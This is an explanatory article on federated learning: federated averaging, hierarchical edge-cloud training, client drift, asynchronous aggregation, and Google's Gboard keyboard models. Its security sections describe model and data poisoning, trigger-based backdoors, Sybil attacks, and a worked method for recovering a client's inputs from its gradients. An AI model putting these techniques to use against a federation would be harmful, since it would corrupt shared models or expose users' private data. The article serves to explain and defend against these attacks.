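# Federated learning across edge and cloud nodes: coordination, security and governance

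## What federated learning is and how one round of it works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many machines, without first gathering the data in one place. Such a model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training means gradually adjusting them until the model's predictions fit a set of examples. Usually the examples are stored in a data centre. In federated learning, the machines that hold the examples, called clients, do the training themselves, and each sends only an update, which is the change in the parameters that it computed from its own data. A server, called the coordinator, combines the updates into a new version of the shared model.

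Researchers at Google introduced federated learning for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016). They noted that the data best suited to improving a phone's keyboard or photo app is often too private or too large to send to a data centre. People type passwords and messages to friends, for example. Public text such as Wikipedia is a poor substitute because people write differently when they chat. Typed text also needs no labelling by hand, because the next word a person enters is the correct answer for the model's prediction. Google's public announcement, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), presented the technique as a way to do machine learning without having to store the data in the cloud. The 2016 paper acknowledged that users still have to place some trust in the server that coordinates the training,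 which later accounts sometimes omit.

The definition has since broadened and no longer requires data to stay on the device, although it does in the classic design. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, extended the definition from phones to any group of "entities", including hospitals and companies, but still required raw data to stay where it is. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dropped that condition and instead required that clients keep control over their data, the computations that may use it and how anonymous the results are. The definition therefore also covers Google's newest phone system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), in which phones upload encrypted training data to trusted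 execution environments. These are hardware-isolated parts of a server, designed so that the operator cannot read their memory.

### One round, step by step

According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), the core steps of the classic design are still the most widely used, whatever variations practitioners add. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how a round ran in Google's production system for Android phones, and the steps below follow that account up to the release.

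1. Selection. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network report that they are available. Out of what may be tens of thousands in a given time window, the coordinator picks a few hundred and tells the others when to try again.
2. Download. Each selected phone receives the current parameters and a plan of the computation it is to run.
3. Local training. The phone runs the plan on its own examples, adjusting its copy of the parameters as it goes.
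4. Upload. The phone sends its update to the coordinator and clears away its temporary files.
5. Combination. The coordinator combines the updates that arrive in time and ignores the stragglers. If too few phones report, it abandons the round and the shared model stays as it was.
6. Release. The first five steps make up a round, and the coordinator repeats them until the engineer in charge stops the training. Only then can a version reach users.

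Releasing a model is a separate process from training it. As Avent and colleagues describe it, the application's owner checks the chosen model by hand, compares it with its predecessor on some devices, and then rolls it out in stages so that the owner can withdraw a bad version before it reaches too many people. During training, phones hold partly trained models but don't use them to make predictions that users see. The survey also gives rough figures for a phone federation of its time: 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training in total.

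### Federated averaging

The standard rule for the combination step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the 2016 paper. In the form that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give it, the rule reads:

new model = old model + Σ (weight of client × update from client)

The sum runs over the clients in the round. Each client's weight is the number of records it holds divided by the total held by all clients in the round, so the weights add up to one.

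Take three clients and a single parameter.

| Client | Records | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Together | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.14 |

If the parameter was 2.00 before the round, it is 2.14 afterwards. A plain average of the three updates would have raised it by 0.20. The weighted average is smaller because client A, which has the largest update, has the least data. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model.

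Averaging two good neural networks can produce a very bad one. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images. The average performed badly when the models started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set clearly better than either model alone when they started from the same ones. The second result is the relevant one for FedAvg because every round starts from a common model, but it was observed in particular networks and does not prove that averaging works in general.

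FedAvg was designed to reduce communication by letting each client take many training steps before it reports back. If clients reported after every small step, the federation would need a great many rounds, and phones have slow and unreliable connections. In a test on next-word prediction, with 10 million public posts grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients, FedAvg needed 35 rounds to reach 10.5 per cent accuracy, while the one-step version needed 820. In some of the experiments, however, training clients for too long between rounds stopped progress or made the model worse.

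FedAvg is still the default after ten years. Chen and colleagues list fourteen federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and all of them offer it.

### Phones, institutions and data centres

The two main types of federation are cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation has very many small, unreliable clients, such as phones or sensors. A cross-silo federation has a few large, identifiable clients, such as hospitals training on their medical records or banks training a fraud detector. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a range of two to hundreds of clients for cross-silo federations and well beyond millions for cross-device ones. It presents these types as only two of many possible arrangements.

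Both differ from ordinary distributed training, in which one owner spreads the work over many machines in a data centre to finish faster. That owner can shuffle the data and divide it evenly. In a federation, the coordinator can neither see the data nor change how it is divided. The comparison below draws on the survey by Avent and colleagues.

| | One data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
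| Clients | 1 to 1,000 machines of one owner | 2 to 100 organisations or sites | Up to 10 billion devices |
| Data | Central store, open to every machine | Separate, with each organisation | Separate, with each device |
| Availability | Almost always | Almost always | A fraction at any time |
| Identity | Coordinator can address each machine | Coordinator can address each client | Coordinator has no client identifiers |
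| Participation | Can be in every round | Can be in every round | Often one round per task |

The data in a federation arises on devices such as phones, cameras or vibration sensors in a factory. The coordinator usually runs in the cloud, in a remote data centre. Between the devices and the cloud there may be edge servers, which are machines near the clients, such as at a base station or a regional hub. They can combine nearby clients' updates before sending the result to the cloud. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, count gateways as a further layer in systems built from small connected devices. Gateways filter and buffer what the devices send.

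Because nobody can shuffle the data across clients, it is nearly always non-IID. Data is IID ("independent and identically distributed") across clients when each client's portion looks like a random sample of the whole, and non-IID when the distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting images of handwritten digits by digit and dealing them out to 100 clients so that most had examples of only two digits. A client with only threes and eights computes updates that suit those digits. In one of their tests, ten clients took part in each round and each made 20 passes over its own images. A small image-recognition network needed 18 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy with shuffled data and 173 with the sorted data.

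In real federations, data is typically not independent and identically distributed (non-IID) across clients. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, when they are charging, so the clients available at any hour come disproportionately from certain longitudes. Training cannot average away some differences between clients. If two groups of people would rightly continue the same sentence with different words, a single model cannot suit both. Non-IID data also affects security, because many defences look for updates that stand out from the rest and, as Dang and colleagues point out, an honest client with unusual data may stand out just as a dishonest one does.

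### Who might misbehave

The mildest threat from a coordinator is the kind security researchers call "honest but curious". The coordinator follows the protocol exactly, but its operator keeps and studies the updates it receives. These updates can reveal a lot about a user's data. McMahan and colleagues noted that in a simple kind of language model, where each word has its own parameter, the parameters that change reveal exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation addresses this case with a cryptographic protocol that gives the coordinator the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones.

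Protecting against a dishonest coordinator is harder because its operator can change the procedure itself. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a released model can depend on any one person's data, partly by adding random noise. In the version that gave Google's keyboard models their formal guarantees, the server added the noise, and users had no way to check that it did. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that those guarantees depend on the server actually adding it.

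Clients can cheat as well. A client sees the shared model in every round it joins and decides what to send back. The potential harm depends on the federation. One bad phone among millions may have little effect and never be selected again, whereas one bad institution among ten can take part in every round. An attacker may also register many false clients, which is called a Sybil attack. The 2016 paper explicitly excluded corrupted updates from its scope. Bonawitz and colleagues used an Android feature to verify that phones were genuine devices running genuine software, but conceded that this does not stop someone from using many genuine phones to manipulate the model.

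Finally, there are outsiders, who control neither the coordinator nor a client. They can eavesdrop on, alter or replay traffic between the two. Once the model is in use, they can also query it to copy it or to work out whether a certain person's data was used in training.

The attacks that matter most for the model itself go by the name of poisoning. Two terms describe how an attacker gets in:

- Data poisoning means altering the data on which a client trains. The client then follows the procedure faithfully and produces a harmful update.
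- Model poisoning means altering the update itself. Suppose client A in the example above multiplies its update by ten and sends +5.0 in place of +0.5: the combined change jumps from +0.14 to +0.59, although A holds only a tenth of the data.

Two more describe what the attacker wants:

- An untargeted attack, also called a Byzantine attack, degrades the whole model, so that it becomes less accurate for everybody.
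- A backdoor leaves the model's behaviour normal except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In the example that Avent and colleagues use, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird"; afterwards the model takes any green car with that mark for a bird.

Backdoors are the harder of the two to notice, because a model with a backdoor will usually still do well on a test of overall accuracy. The two aims are not sharply distinct, however, since an attacker may want a model that fails for nearly all clients but works for a favoured few.

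### What to ask of any federation

Federations differ so much in size and purpose that comparing them requires a common set of questions, and three are enough. The first is how the nodes are coordinated, which covers who selects the clients, where their updates are combined, and what happens when some clients are slow or absent.

Protecting the data can conflict with protecting the model. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates in the example above, the coordinator receives only the total of +0.59 and cannot trace it to client A. Avent and colleagues observed in 2019 that mechanisms that protect privacy can make attacks and failures particularly hard to detect.

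Much of what the model becomes is decided before the first round. *Fairness in Federated Learning* places the formulation of the problem at the start of the process, including the objective and the measure of error that training will reduce. In the phone systems, an engineer also decides when to stop training, and the application's owner decides what to release. Removing the central server does not settle who makes these decisions. Avent and colleagues asked who chooses the model to train in networks where clients exchange updates directly, and who is responsible for fixing it when it fails. They suggested that the choice might be made by a central authority, by the client that proposes the task, or by the participants through some form of consensus.

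## Training through devices, edge servers and the cloud

A cloud coordinator can reach every client in a federation, but only over slow and unpredictable connections. A server at a base station has fast connections but reaches only nearby devices, and a model trained on so few clients is less accurate. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a design where each edge server frequently averages the models from nearby devices, and the cloud averages the edge servers' models less often.

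Their algorithm, HierFAVG (hierarchical federated averaging), has two settings: κ₁, the number of local training steps between edge averages, and κ₂, the number of edge averages between cloud averages.

1. Every device starts from the same parameters.
2. Each device takes κ₁ training steps on its own data.
3. Each device sends its parameters to its edge server, which averages them with FedAvg's weights.
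4. The edge server sends the average back, and its devices continue from there with step 2.
5. Once the edge servers have averaged κ₂ times, they send their models to the cloud. The cloud averages these in turn and weights each by the number of records held under that edge server.
6. The cloud's model goes down to all devices, and the cycle starts again.

In HierFAVG, devices send their full parameters instead of updates. The average is the same because the devices under one server all started from the same model. If κ₂ is 1, every edge average goes straight to the cloud, and HierFAVG becomes ordinary FedAvg.

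### What the middle tier saves

Suppose 1,000 devices are split evenly among 20 edge servers, and every device takes 1,000 local steps. Each edge server averages its devices' models every 5 steps, and the cloud averages the edge servers' models every 50. Each device then uploads 200 times, for a total of 200,000 uploads to the edge servers. The cloud averages 20 times and receives 20 models each time, or 400 uploads in all. Without edge servers, a cloud that averaged every 5 steps would receive all 200,000 uploads.

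The hierarchy reduces traffic only on the link to the cloud, since devices still send 200,000 uploads to the edge servers. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit, because a cloud without edge servers could average every 50 steps, as HierFAVG's cloud does, and would then receive 20,000 uploads. Compared with that arrangement, the hierarchy cuts the cloud's traffic by a factor of 50 but makes every device upload ten times as often.

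### The simulations of 2019

Liu and colleagues tested HierFAVG in simulation, with 50 clients under five edge servers. The clients trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The MNIST network had 21,840 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about 5.9 million. All simulated devices had the same speed and connection, and the researchers assumed that communication with the cloud took ten times as long as with an edge server.

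In the MNIST tests, each client held images of a single digit. In the "edge-IID" arrangement, the ten clients under each edge server covered all ten digits, so together they resembled the whole federation. In the "edge-NIID" arrangement, they covered only five. For CIFAR-10, each client held two categories and was assigned to an edge server at random. The table gives the training time and device energy needed to reach 85 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10. The cloud averaged the models every 60 local steps on MNIST and every 50 on CIFAR-10.

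| Edge averages per cloud average | MNIST, edge-IID | MNIST, edge-NIID | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FedAvg) | 385.9 s, 29.4 J | 405.5 s, 30.8 J | 109,800 s, 7,117.5 J |
| 2 | 251.1 s, 21.9 J | 312.4 s, 28.6 J | 75,760 s, 6,731 J |
| 4 (MNIST) or 5 (CIFAR-10) | 177.3 s, 10.1 J | 218.5 s, 26.9 J | 65,330 s, 9,635 J |
| 10 | 97.7 s, 19 J | 148.4 s, 28.9 J | 49,350 s, 13,135 J |

More frequent edge averaging shortened training in every column. Energy use did not follow the same pattern, because each edge average requires another upload from every device. With the large CIFAR-10 network, ten edge averages per cloud average used 85 per cent more energy than FedAvg.

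Two of these entries are probably misprints. The paper gives the time and energy needed for one training step and one upload. By those figures, the MNIST run of 177.3 seconds would use about 22 joules, not 10.1, and the CIFAR-10 run of 13,135 joules would last about 61,000 seconds, not 49,350. With these corrections, training time still decreases with each row in every column, but the energy minimum in the edge-IID column disappears.

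The survey *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019) reports that HierFAVG missed a 90 per cent accuracy target in some non-IID simulations, for example when the data under the edge servers differed greatly from the overall data or when there were many edge servers.

### Client drift

Between averaging steps, each client's parameters move towards values that fit its own data. Researchers call this client drift, and it affects any federation with non-IID data.

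Take a model with one parameter, w, and two equally weighted clients. Client A's loss, the measure of error that its training reduces, is w². Client B's loss is 4(w − 1)². On its own, A would settle at w = 0 and B at w = 1. The joint optimum is the value at which their slopes cancel:

2w + 8(w − 1) = 0, so w = 0.8

The joint optimum lies nearer to B's optimum because B's loss rises four times as steeply. But if each client trains to its own optimum before the coordinator averages, the average is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which reflects where each client's optimum lies but not how steeply the loss rises around it. The mean of the two losses is 0.625 there, against 0.40 at the joint optimum.

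More rounds do not help. The clients start the next round at 0.5, train to 0 and 1 again, and the coordinator averages them to 0.5 again. Shorter local training does help. With a step size of 0.1, repeated rounds settle at these values:

| Local steps per round | Value of w after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

FedAvg depends on long local training to save communication, however, and so does DiLoCo, a method for training language models on computers far apart.

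HierFAVG eases this conflict when A and B share an edge server, because the server can average their models often without contacting the cloud. If one edge server has only clients like A and another has only clients like B, edge averaging does not bring the two groups' models closer together. Liu and colleagues found the same distinction when they derived an upper bound on how far HierFAVG can stray from training on pooled data. The part of the bound due to differences between edge servers grows exponentially with both κ₁ and κ₂, while the part due to differences between clients under the same server grows exponentially with κ₁ but only quadratically with κ₂.

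Two design rules follow from this. For a given rate of cloud averaging, edge servers should average as often as the devices' batteries allow. And if the combined data of each edge server's clients resembles that of the whole federation, the cloud can average less often with little effect on training. The MNIST simulations supported the second rule. With edge averages every 60 steps, less frequent cloud averaging barely changed training speed in the edge-IID arrangement but slowed training in the edge-NIID one. The rule is harder to apply in practice, because devices usually connect to a nearby edge server and neighbours may well have similar data.

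### Two corrections: FedProx and SCAFFOLD

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced FedProx, which limits how far each client's model moves from the shared model. It adds a penalty to the client's loss that grows with the square of the distance between the two models. A coefficient, μ, sets the penalty's strength.

If the penalty in the two-client example is (μ/2) × (w − shared w)² and both clients train to convergence in every round, the shared w settles at 0.5 with μ = 0, as before. It settles at 0.62 with μ = 2 and at 0.71 with μ = 8. With μ = 100 it settles at 0.79, but each round closes less than 5 per cent of the remaining distance. FedProx therefore reduces the bias without removing it, and a stronger penalty slows training. The review *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) identifies the choice of μ as one of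 the method's main difficulties.

*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects the direction of local training instead of limiting its distance. Each client keeps an estimate of its own slope, called a control variate, and the coordinator keeps one for the whole federation. At every local step, the client subtracts its own estimate from the slope it just computed and adds the coordinator's. If all the estimates are zero, SCAFFOLD is the same as FedAvg.

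At the joint optimum of 0.8, A's slope is 1.6 and B's is −1.6. Under FedAvg, A would move towards 0 and B towards 1. Under SCAFFOLD with accurate estimates, the corrected slope is zero for both, so they stay at 0.8 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) states more generally that, with the ideal correction, all clients converge towards the same optimum.

SCAFFOLD requires each client to keep its control variate from one round to the next. It therefore suits cross-silo federations, where a hospital can take part in every round, better than cross-device ones, where a phone may join only once and have no earlier estimate to use. Neither method makes the joint optimum good for every client. Client A's loss is 0.64 at the joint optimum of 0.8, but it could be zero if the client had its own model.

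### Measurements from 2026

*EdgeFaaS* (Vadnere, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for running programs across small devices, edge servers and the cloud, and reports a test of hierarchical training on real machines. The test used 100 Raspberry Pi computers at five locations, with a workstation at each location as the edge server and rented machines in Amazon's cloud. The task was again MNIST. Every device took 2,500 training steps and uploaded its model every 100 steps.

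The hierarchy was faster, and dividing the devices into more, smaller clusters made it faster still. But accuracy fell from 84.74 per cent when the cloud averaged all 100 devices directly to 70.96 per cent with ten clusters of ten devices. The paper attributes the drop to the small clusters, whose averaged models draw on fewer examples and generalise less well.

However, their comparison adds edge servers and reduces cloud averaging at the same time. In the arrangement without edge servers, the cloud averaged 25 times. In the hierarchical ones, each edge server averaged five times before passing its model on, so the cloud averaged only five times. Liu and colleagues had kept the rate of cloud averaging fixed and added edge averages in between. The drop in accuracy therefore shows the effect of replacing cloud averages with edge averages, as an operator would do to save traffic. It does not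 show that adding an edge tier in itself harms a model. Even the best figure is low for this task, on which McMahan and colleagues had reached 99 per cent.

Measurements from the same test bed can be used to check the assumption that the cloud takes ten times as long to reach as the edge. Round trips from a device took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds to an edge server and 0.16 to 0.21 seconds to the cloud. Depending on the location, the cloud took two to eight times as long. Round-trip time is only a rough guide to how long a whole model takes to upload, but a smaller ratio would mean that edge servers help less than the simulations found.

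Two other experiments measured energy. *PowerScale* (2026) presents a system for training across data centres, in which machines wait for each other only within a regional cluster and the clusters exchange models without waiting. The system reached the same accuracy as FedAvg with 3.9 times less energy. Idle energy, the energy machines use while waiting, fell by a factor of about 15, while the energy used for computing changed only modestly. *Performance and Energy Trade-Off Analysis of Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2026) compared plant disease classifiers, giving equal weight to predictive performance, energy and time. Each client received a similar sample of every class, so the results do not account for client drift.

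### Slow and vanishing devices

HierFAVG assumes that every device takes part in every average, but phones can run out of power, lose their connection or go back into use halfway through training, and some are slow. The Google system that Bonawitz and colleagues described selects about 30 per cent more phones than it needs, to make up for the stragglers it ignores. FedProx instead lets a slow client stop early, and the coordinator uses whatever part of the work the client has done. Both are still synchronous, meaning that the coordinator collects one set of updates before it produces a new model.

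Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, measured how much waiting for slow phones delays training in Meta's production system. Training times varied by a factor of more than 100 across millions of phones. A round that required updates from 1,000 phones and discarded none lasted 21 times as long as the average phone needed. Doubling the number of phones training at once, from 1,300 to 2,600, shortened training by only 17 per cent and increased communication by 73 per cent.

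Papaya uses an asynchronous method called FedBuff, which Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. FedBuff has no rounds, so phones don't have to wait for slower ones. Any available phone downloads the current version of the model, trains it, and uploads its update when ready. The server collects updates in a buffer. Once the buffer contains a set number of them, the server combines them into a new version and empties the buffer.

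It may, however, send an update to a model that has since moved on. FedBuff counts how many new versions the server has produced since the phone's download and gives the update this weight:

weight = 1 / √(1 + delay in versions)

An update with no delay gets full weight, one that is three versions old gets half, and one that is eight versions old gets a third. In Papaya, the weight also depends on the number of examples the phone trained on. A larger buffer reduces delays, because fewer new versions appear while a phone is training, but the model then changes less often. Nguyen and colleagues chose a buffer of ten updates for their simulations, while the main Papaya experiments used 100.

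The simulations counted client trips, each made up of one download, one pass of training and one upload. The table shows how many thousand trips each method needed to reach a target accuracy with 1,000 clients training at once. FedAsync changes the model after every update. FedAvgM is FedAvg with momentum, so the server carries part of its previous change into the next.

| Task and target | FedBuff | FedAsync | FedAvgM | FedAvg | FedProx |
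|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces, 90% | 31.9 | 37.1 | 104 | 231 | 228 |
| Sentiment of tweets, 69% | 124.7 | 308.9 | 216 | over 600 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 67.5 | 73.3 | 122.7 | 386.7 | 292.7 |

The trip counts exclude waiting time, so FedBuff's lead here comes from updating the model more often, not from shorter waits. With 1,000 clients training at once, FedBuff produced a new version after every ten updates and the synchronous methods after every 1,000. When only ten clients trained at once, FedBuff and FedAvgM performed about equally. FedProx's savings were modest, at 1 per cent of FedAvg's trips on the faces and 24 per cent on CIFAR-10.

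Huba and colleagues then compared FedBuff with synchronous training on real phones. They trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android devices, running both methods at the same time so that they drew on the same phones. FedBuff, the asynchronous method, was about twice as fast when few phones were training at once. With many phones, it was about five times as fast and needed roughly an eighth of the communication. They estimated that about half of the speed-up came from producing new versions of the model more often, and the rest from not discarding slow phones.

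### Who is left out

Discarding the slowest phones changes what the model learns, because they often have the most training examples. The effect shows in the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word (lower is better). Huba and colleagues gave each method one million client updates, then tested the models on all clients and separately on those at the 75th and 99th percentiles of data volume.

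| Method | All clients | 75th percentile | 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waits for all selected phones | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.60 |
| Synchronous, discards the slowest | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.63 |
| Asynchronous (FedBuff) | 57.32 | 55.71 | 38.51 | 18.28 |

Discarding the slowest phones made training seven times as fast but raised perplexity by 53 per cent for the people with the most data. The average over all clients rose by only 7 per cent, so the average alone does not show most of the damage. FedBuff kept the speed and avoided the bias. Its perplexity is lower in every column partly because it also turned the same million updates into many more versions of the model.

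All three methods stopped any phone that took longer than four minutes. The comparison therefore does not measure how much the model lost by lacking data from slower phones, or from phones that are seldom idle, charging and on an unmetered network. In Google's 2026 keyboard system, phones only upload encrypted data and do no training.

Weighting by delay can also introduce bias. If client B in the earlier example is always eight versions late, its updates always count one third as much, and the point at which the two clients balance moves from 0.8 to about 0.57. If client A also returns so quickly that it sends three updates for each one of B's, the point moves to about 0.31. In a population of 100 million, few phones return often enough for this difference in update frequency to matter much. It matters more in a small federation where the same clients take part repeatedly. *Mitigating Participation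 Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) is a later paper on this problem.

Asynchronous training also conflicts with the usual form of secure aggregation, in which clients add random masks to their updates and the masks cancel out when the coordinator adds up all the updates of a round. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So and Güler, 2021) points out that a buffer may contain updates from different rounds, whose masks do not cancel, and presents a protocol for that case. Papaya uses protected hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Each phone sends its masked update to an ordinary server and sends the protected hardware a 16-byte seed from which the mask can be regenerated. Once the buffer is full, the hardware releases the sum of the masks and the server subtracts it. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a later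 Meta system that draws on Papaya's design to collect statistics from up to billions of devices in one or a few rounds.

### Star, hierarchy and peer-to-peer

Classic federated learning uses a star topology, in which every client connects to one central coordinator. HierFAVG arranges the nodes in a tree instead. A peer-to-peer network has no central coordinator, so each node exchanges what it has learned with its neighbours.

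| | Star | Hierarchy | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops if a server fails | All training | With the cloud, exchange between regions; with an edge server, its own region | There is no server to fail |
| Where a bad update goes | To all clients with the next model | First to devices under the same edge server, then to all through the cloud | From neighbour to neighbour, at no fixed pace |
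| Where a control could sit | At the coordinator | At devices, edge servers and the cloud | At each node, for itself |

A hierarchy can confine a breakdown to one region. In EdgeFaaS, for example, a local controller restarts a task that fails to report in time and informs the central controller only after several attempts. But a hierarchy also increases the number of critical machines. Dang and colleagues warn that gateways and roadside or industrial edge servers are attractive targets because an attacker who controls one can poison the model or replace it. In the federation of 1,000 devices, one edge server accounts for a twentieth of the data, as much as 50 devices combined.

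Suppose instead that a single device sends a manipulated update. The update has a weight of 1/50 at the edge server, whose model has a weight of 1/20 in the cloud, so its overall weight is 1/1,000, the same as in a star. But the other 49 devices under that edge server may train on the damaged model through several edge averages before the cloud dilutes it. The edge server could detect an odd model among the 50 it receives, whereas the cloud receives only 20 averages, in which any single device's contribution is barely visible.

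Individual updates therefore have to be screened low in the tree. Dang and colleagues suggest simple filtering and device integrity checks near the devices, screening for anomalies at the gateways, and keeping records at the edge and cloud servers of where updates came from. They add that asynchronous training makes anomalies harder to trace to their source and is open to replayed updates, while synchronous training is easier to block by withholding updates.

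Peer-to-peer networks have no central server to attack, but they also lack central control. Kanjo and Aslanov (2026) propose *Node Learning*, in which each node keeps its own model and merges it with parts of its neighbours' models when that seems useful. The nodes don't need to have the same model or even the same task. Knowledge spreads by diffusion, and mistakes could presumably spread the same way. Withdrawing a bad version is straightforward in a star network, but would be very hard here because no node would have a complete list of the others that had absorbed it. Kanjo and Aslanov leave proofs of convergence and exhaustive tests to future work.

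### Whether hierarchy does more than save communication

Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI* that a hierarchy with edge servers, usually seen as a way to reduce traffic, also changes how errors spread, where an operator can protect privacy, and how training works. Different layers could use different training methods, with light computation on the devices and a method that enforces agreement higher up. They do not recommend adding layers for their own sake, because each layer brings new interfaces where delays and distortions can build up, and a hierarchy moves bottlenecks without removing them. The article is conceptual and reports no experiments, so evidence for these claims has to come from elsewhere.

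The 2019 simulations support the claim about training only where communicating with the cloud takes more time or resources than communicating with the edge. In the edge-NIID tests, the cloud always averaged every 60 local steps. Based on the paper's resource-use figures, FedAvg needed about 145 of these cycles to reach 85 per cent accuracy, while HierFAVG, with ten edge averages per cycle, needed 38. Learning did improve, since the devices did about a quarter as much computation with HierFAVG. But if links to the cloud were as fast and used as few resources as links to the edge, the cloud could average all clients every six steps, and there would be no reason to average only some of them. *PowerScale*'s savings similarly depend on communication limits, since they come from less long-distance communication and less waiting.

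Edge servers also change whom clients have to trust, whatever the price of a connection. Without secure aggregation, the operator of an edge server can see individual updates, while the cloud operator can see only regional averages. This is an advantage if clients trust the edge operator more than the cloud operator, as the departments of one hospital might, and a disadvantage if they trust it less. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues therefore suggest that, where privacy is the main concern, the number of layers should depend more on whom clients trust than on how traffic flows.

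This part of their case is the most convincing but has the least evidence behind it. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, time and energy, and Vadnere and colleagues measured accuracy and time. Neither group introduced a dishonest client or a compromised edge server. HierFAVG's edge servers also average whatever updates they receive. To act as a gate that can hold back or reject updates, an edge server would need a rule for doing so and an operator with the authority to apply it. Federations of public institutions settle this by agreement.

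## Google's phone keyboard from 2017 to 2025: training on the device

Google writes the client software for Gboard, its phone keyboard app, and also runs the coordinator and decides which models to release. Google began training Gboard models on phones in 2017 and has since published designs, test results and privacy guarantees, which gives Gboard the longest public record of any large federation. The app had more than a billion installs by 2018.

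### What the phones trained

The keyboard could suggest web searches, such as looking up a restaurant where the user had typed that they wanted to eat. A model trained on Google's servers produced these suggestions. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes an early second model, trained on phones, that held back the suggestions users were likely to ignore. Whenever a suggestion appeared, the phone recorded the time of day, the first model's score, the user's past clicks and whether the user clicked this time. It saved these records in a local database, where old ones expired. The phone later used them to train the second model, a logistic regression that estimated the probability of a click from a weighted sum of the other recorded values, and uploaded the change in the weights.

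A phone trained only while it was idle, charging and on WiFi or another unmetered network, and it stopped if any of these conditions changed. It also needed at least 2 GB of memory and a language setting of US or Canadian English. The coordinator tried to start a round with 100 phones every five minutes, but could start with as few as 80. The round counted only if at least 80 per cent of the phones reported back within two minutes.

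Most rounds took place around midnight in North America, and hardly any around noon. Many of the phones available at midday were in India, where US English is a common default, and some were probably older ones whose batteries no longer lasted the day. The model's measured error rose during the day and fell at night as the mix of phones changed.

The engineers could not look at the training examples, so they developed the model on synthetic and donated data, then checked whether its weights made sense. Checking weights works for a logistic regression, but hardly for a neural network with millions of parameters.

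Gboard's next-word model is a neural network trained on users' phones. Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had about 1.4 million parameters and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for the older model, which used counts of word sequences. A neural network trained in a data centre on other text did equally well in this test but worse in live use.

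Other models trained on phones completed phrases, re-ranked candidate words during typing or decided when to correct a word. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a model that learned to spell letter by letter, so that engineers could use it to generate words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, such as new slang. Such a model could also generate a password if it had memorised one.

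### How updates reveal data

In all these cases the typed text stayed on the phone, but the updates did not, and an update can contain an exact copy of the data behind it. Consider a layer of a neural network that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, called a bias:

output = weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + bias

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. If s is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the gradients are:

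gradient of weightⱼ = s × inputⱼ

gradient of bias = s

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives inputⱼ. For the inputs 3, 0 and 5 and a slope s of 0.2, the weight gradients are 0.6, 0 and 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2. The divisions return 3, 0 and 5 exactly. After one training step, the update is the gradient times a constant, which cancels in the division. The method fails only if s is zero.

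When a step uses several examples, their gradients add up. Suppose a second example has the inputs 1, 4 and 1 and a slope of 0.3. The weight gradients are now 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3 and the bias gradient is 0.5, so the divisions give 1.8, 2.4 and 2.6, a mixture that matches neither example. Depth also helps protect the data, because the division gives the input of the layer it is applied to, and only the first layer's input is the raw data.

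Attackers therefore use a more general method called gradient inversion. They guess an input, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the guess until that update resembles the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that extend this approach to large batches, updates from several rounds, and language models.

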